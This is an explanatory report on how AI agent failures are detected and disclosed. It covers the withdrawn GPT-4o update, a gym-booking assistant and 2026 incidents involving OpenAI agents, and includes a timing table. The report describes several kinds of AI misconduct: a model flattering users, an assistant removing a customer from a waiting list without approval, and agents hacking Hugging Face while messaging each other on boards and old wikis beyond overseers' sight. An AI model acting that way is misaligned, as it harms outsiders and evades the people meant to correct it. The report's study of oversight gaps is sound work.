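The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was a failure of feedback rather than of logging. The company released the update to ChatGPT on 25 April, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said publicly that it had added a new reward signal to the training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

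The training software could not distinguish a thumbs-up for a correct answer from one for a flattering answer.

Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and a live comparison with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. None of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision. The live comparison was unlikely to contradict the ratings, because both measured whether users were pleased.

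On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took only about 24 hours because OpenAI had kept the old weights. It also said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

### A place on a gym's waiting list

Most failures are much smaller. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) discusses an August 2026 news report about an AI assistant that used a gym's booking system to book classes further ahead than the gym allowed and to remove another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it.

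To undo the change, the gym would need to know who had been on the waiting list and in what order. A log entry that stored the list before and after the change would let staff restore it in a minute, but an entry such as "waiting list updated" would not help. The gym also has to keep this log itself, because the assistant belongs to a customer. The person who lost her place can't see the assistant's transcript and may never learn that an agent was involved.

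### How long detection and disclosure took

The table counts days from the first known event in each case. "Noticed" means that someone at the named organisation had seen the behaviour, whether or not anyone understood it.

| Case | Event | Noticed | Disclosed | Days to notice | Days to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents' message board in training | 12 May 2026 | About 26 May | 5 August, to the public | About 14 | 85 |
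| Hugging Face: the breach | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | 16 July, to the public | 2 or fewer | 5 |
| OpenAI: its agents' part in the breach | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July, to the public | 9 | 10 |
| OpenAI: the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September, to the government | 44 to 74 | 84 |
| Anthropic: breaches during tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July, to the public | At most about 120 | At least 91 for the earliest |
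| OpenAI: flattery in GPT-4o | 25 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April, to the public | 2 | 4 |

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first publicly described the message board's role in the attack in a conference talk on 5 August. OpenAI also described the earlier boards in that talk.

The two incidents noticed fastest both affected somebody outside the agent's operator. Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems, and ChatGPT's users could see the flattery in every answer. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice what its agent had done. With only six cases, this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason for the shop to make complaining easy.

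In the Hugging Face case, missing times and erased activity caused little of the delay, but they made the incident harder to reconstruct afterwards. OpenAI lost more time because it hadn't searched its training records, and because people who had seen the message board did not stop the tests or make its significance clear to those in charge. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had no measurement of flattery, but it had also received a warning that it decided not to follow.

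These failures need different remedies. The shop can fix a missing field by changing its code. If traces go unread, the shop needs software that searches them and staff with time to look at the results. If staff see an overpayment and carry on, the shop needs a rule about who must stop the component and after how many wrong refunds.

Hugging Face adopted this last kind of remedy. The attack happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

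### Why the cases can't settle the question

These incidents became public because they were serious, they affected outsiders, or a company chose to describe them. Similar incidents at companies with poor records may never become known. OpenAI's prominence on the list could mean that its agents misbehave more often, it keeps better records, or it discloses more.

Most of the accounts also come from the company at fault. Even the independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach had limits that OpenAI set. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and the investigation did not cover the warnings in May, OpenAI's response or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they considered the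 risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when choosing their wording. One commenter on LessWrong called the terms "extremely restrictive" and argued for access like that of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations to go further, with outsiders determining whether particular training runs taught an agent to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

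Outside investigators have already found agent activity that OpenAI had not disclosed. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, which relays a Reuters report, six groups of investigators identified more than ten further websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate during a test. Some were obscure, two-decade-old wikis. The agents were not supposed to post on the web, so a search limited to the package store would have missed these messages.

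The cases also lack a comparison. OpenAI had extensive records and its agents still broke into another company, but we don't know what would have happened if it had kept fewer records or read the same ones sooner. A better study would take every alert from several companies over a year, including those that staff dismissed, and compare what happened after staff stopped a run with what happened after they let it continue. It would need to include harmless alerts, which companies have little reason to publish.
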